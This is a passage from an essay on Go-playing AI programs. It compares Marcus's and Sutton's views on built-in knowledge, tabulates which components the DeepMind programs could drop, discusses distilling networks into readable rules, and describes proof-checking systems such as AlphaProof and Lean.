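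Buckner's account only partly fits Go. AlphaGo's policy network has no pooling steps, because pooling discards exact positions and moving a stone by one point can kill a group. But its layers build more general features out of simpler ones, and Tomlin and colleagues found that terms from teachers' comments were easiest to detect in the later layers. Buckner's term "nuisance variation" also fits the networks' failures, because they haven't fully learned to ignore the direction of a ladder or the size of a ring.

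### What the programs could do without

The claim that symbolic procedures are useful is the easiest of the four to test, because DeepMind kept removing parts of its programs. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Rich Sutton draw nearly opposite lessons from this history.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a mind or program as a function of four things:

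> cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

A true blank slate would learn from experience with no built-in knowledge or ways of representing things, and almost no built-in algorithms. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, but Marcus objects that its programmers had supplied the tree search, the convolutions, the board and the rules. He counts the AlphaGo programs as hybrids that embed deep learning in a symbolic framework, and sees them as evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

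According to Sutton, researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method that relies on more computation eventually overtakes their approach. Go is one of his main examples. He thinks researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

The table shows what happened to the programs' strength without each part.

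| Built-in part | Program without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written input features | AlphaGo Zero | Won 89–11 against the version that beat Ke Jie |
| Human games | AlphaGo Zero | Same match |
| Playouts | Early AlphaGo, with playouts switched off | Fell from 2,890 to 2,177 Elo |
| Playouts | AlphaGo Zero | Same 89–11 match |
| Board symmetry | AlphaZero | Won about 60% against AlphaGo Zero's three-day version |
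| Rules inside the search | MuZero | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero |
| Convolution | KataGo's transformers | Highest-rated KataGo network in November 2026 |
| Tree search during play | AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Fell from 5,185 to 3,055 Elo |
| Tree search during training | None of these programs | |
| Rules for legal moves and scoring | None of these programs | |

AlphaGo Zero dropped three parts at once, so its match can't show how much each contributed. AlphaZero also used far more computing power to generate its games than AlphaGo Zero did. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. The programs kept getting stronger as they dropped almost everything specific to Go, and playouts went from indispensable to unnecessary in about two years. This history favours Sutton on the value of human Go knowledge. In Marcus's formula, built-in knowledge (k) fell almost to zero and built-in representations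 (r) shrank, while built-in algorithms (a) remained.

(Popular accounts tend to start this story too late. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, says that the first AlphaGo had no features specific to Go, but hand-written code supplied most of its policy network's input grids.)

Marcus and Sutton disagree least about search, although it seems to be where they disagree most. Marcus counts tree search as built-in symbolic machinery, and Sutton counts it as a general method that benefits from more computation. Both descriptions are accurate, since Monte Carlo tree search contains no knowledge of Go, but people designed it and put it into every one of these programs. Search has also outlasted handwritten knowledge in chess. In 2023 the developers of Stockfish removed its long-refined handcrafted evaluation and now rely on a network to judge positions, but they kept the search.

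Sutton's history of Go is oversimplified in places. He says that efforts to use human knowledge proved irrelevant or worse once search was working at scale, but in 2007 Crazy Stone's search became competitive on the full board only when Coulom added patterns. Programs could do without this knowledge later, when networks could learn something better.

Sutton's argument also depends on how long one can wait. David Wu, who didn't have DeepMind's computers, saved a good deal of training by putting some Go features back into KataGo. For anybody with a fixed budget, that saving matters more than whether the features will be unnecessary in ten years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a broader version of this point in *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton. He argues that people still supply ingenuity, but now put it into designing the network and its training instead of writing rules. AlphaGo Zero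 is a good example, because it owed much of its strength to residual layers and a shared network, both human inventions. Brooks also wants to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity.

Some of Marcus's own predictions have held up less well. He expected a program for both video games and board games to need more built-in machinery than a program for either, but less than two years later MuZero mastered both with a single method. MuZero used tree search for both, which supports his view that search matters. He also wrote that he would be astonished if a Go program learned as well in a comparable time without convolution or something with a similar function. KataGo's transformers may not count against him, because a transformer also applies the same weights at every point of the board, and nobody has published a comparison with equal training.

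AlphaGo also does little to support Marcus's argument about language. He and others hold that children are born with machinery for handling the tree structure of sentences, and he sees DeepMind's reliance on tree search as further evidence. But a search tree lists possible futures, not the parts of a sentence as a grammatical tree does. Marcus himself thinks that people probably learn to look ahead in games.

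His best argument is about flexibility, which the table doesn't measure. A person who knows Go can say whether a position is symmetrical or has more black stones than white, and can work out where to play in order to lose territory on purpose. AlphaGo could do none of this. The programs lost no strength when built-in parts were removed, so those parts weren't needed for winning, but some other built-in structure might still make a program more flexible.

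### Turning a network back into rules

A network's knowledge of Go can literally be put into symbols, though some people say it can't. A Go network is a computer program, and its weights are numbers in a file. AlphaGo's policy network has 3.9 million weights, which would fill 7,800 pages at 500 to a page. A patient reader could follow the multiplications and arrive at the same move. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* says more generally that any digital computer can in principle simulate whatever someone can digitise precisely enough, given enough time and memory.

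It is even possible to write the network as IF–THEN rules. Each rectifier either passes its number on or replaces it with zero. Once it is clear which rectifiers do which, only multiplication and addition remain, so each move's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A rule would look like this:

> IF these rectifiers pass their numbers on AND those give zero, THEN the score of each move is this weighted sum.

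The trouble is the number of rules. The policy network has twelve layers with rectifiers, and each layer has 192 at every one of 361 points:

> 12 × 192 × 361 = 831,744 rectifiers

The 831,744 hidden units in AlphaGo's policy network could in principle be on or off in 2^831,744 combinations, a number with about 250,000 digits. Most of these combinations never occur, since each input produces just one, but a complete list of those that do could still be as impossible to store as Block's table of replies. The weights describe the same thing much more briefly, but hardly anyone can learn Go from them.

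So the practical limits are length and readability, and a model written in explicit symbols can still be too long or hard to read. Epstein gives two examples. Deep Blue scored positions with a formula of 8,000 terms, and in principle it could have listed every term and its weight to justify a move. The checkers program Chinook relied on a database of 39 trillion endgame positions. It could play perfectly, but it could explain why a move was wrong only by pointing to a better one. Networks can also be partly readable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that the units inside a network may or may not correspond to features a person would recognise.

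The question is then whether a short set of readable rules could play nearly as well as the network. Researchers have tried this with simpler games. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree of yes-or-no questions to imitate a network's answers. Such a tree did better on new cases than one trained directly on the data. For Connect Four, one split they examined separated games played mainly at the edges of the board from games played mainly in the centre.

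Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, went further with the video game Pong. Their method has a loop:

1. The network plays, and the program records what it does in each situation.
2. A decision tree learns to imitate those choices, with extra weight on situations where a wrong move would cost most.
3. The tree plays, and gets into situations that the network would have avoided.
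4. The network supplies the right move for these situations, and the tree trains again.

The resulting tree played as well as the network. For a simplified version of the game, the researchers also proved that their tree never loses, which nobody can do for a Go network. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a network in a similar way to find short programs that drive a simulated racing car. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and did better on unfamiliar tracks, which shows that readable rules can generalise better than the network used to find them.

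Readable rules are easier to produce for these tasks than for Go. The Pong tree received a few quantities that people had chosen, such as the ball's position, rather than the pixels on the screen, and a short rule about those quantities is easy to read. A short rule for Go would need terms such as "alive" or "weak", and deciding whether a group is alive is a large part of what the network does. A tree whose first test was whether the corner group is alive would need another network to perform that test.

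Nobody appears to have extracted readable rules from a Go network that play the full game nearly as well as the network does. The gap can be estimated only roughly, by comparing how often readable models and networks predict human moves. Coulom's patterns did so much less often than AlphaGo's network, though the two were tested on different games. Zhou and colleagues' lists of interactions were long even for ten stones. A better vocabulary may shorten such lists, and some of the shapes that professionals couldn't explain may one day get names, but a short list may not exist.

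### Networks that propose and checkers that verify

If a network's judgement is hard to turn into rules, another option is to check its results instead. AlphaGo Zero had a simple form of this, because ordinary code decided who had won. DeepMind has applied the same idea to mathematics with AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs. A small, fixed part of Lean's software checks every step.

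*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a design close to AlphaZero's. AlphaProof's network suggests the next step of a proof, as AlphaZero's suggests a move. Lean carries out the step and returns what is left to prove, much as the Go code returns the next board. A tree search explores the promising steps, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. For practice, DeepMind had another model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on them before it succeeds.

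AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. A companion program solved the geometry problem, and together they earned a silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the programs took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours total.

A network's bad judgement does less harm in AlphaProof than in KataGo. KataGo can lose a won game because its network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, and the code that enforces the rules registers nothing until the stones are captured. If AlphaProof's network rates a useless step highly, the program wastes time, but Lean still won't accept a false proof. This works because a finished proof can be checked completely with little computation, whereas there is no comparable check for a Go move on a crowded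 board.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Lean, a program that checks proofs, would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps. It can't catch a wrong sign in the theorem itself if the altered statement is also true, so somebody still has to read the statement.
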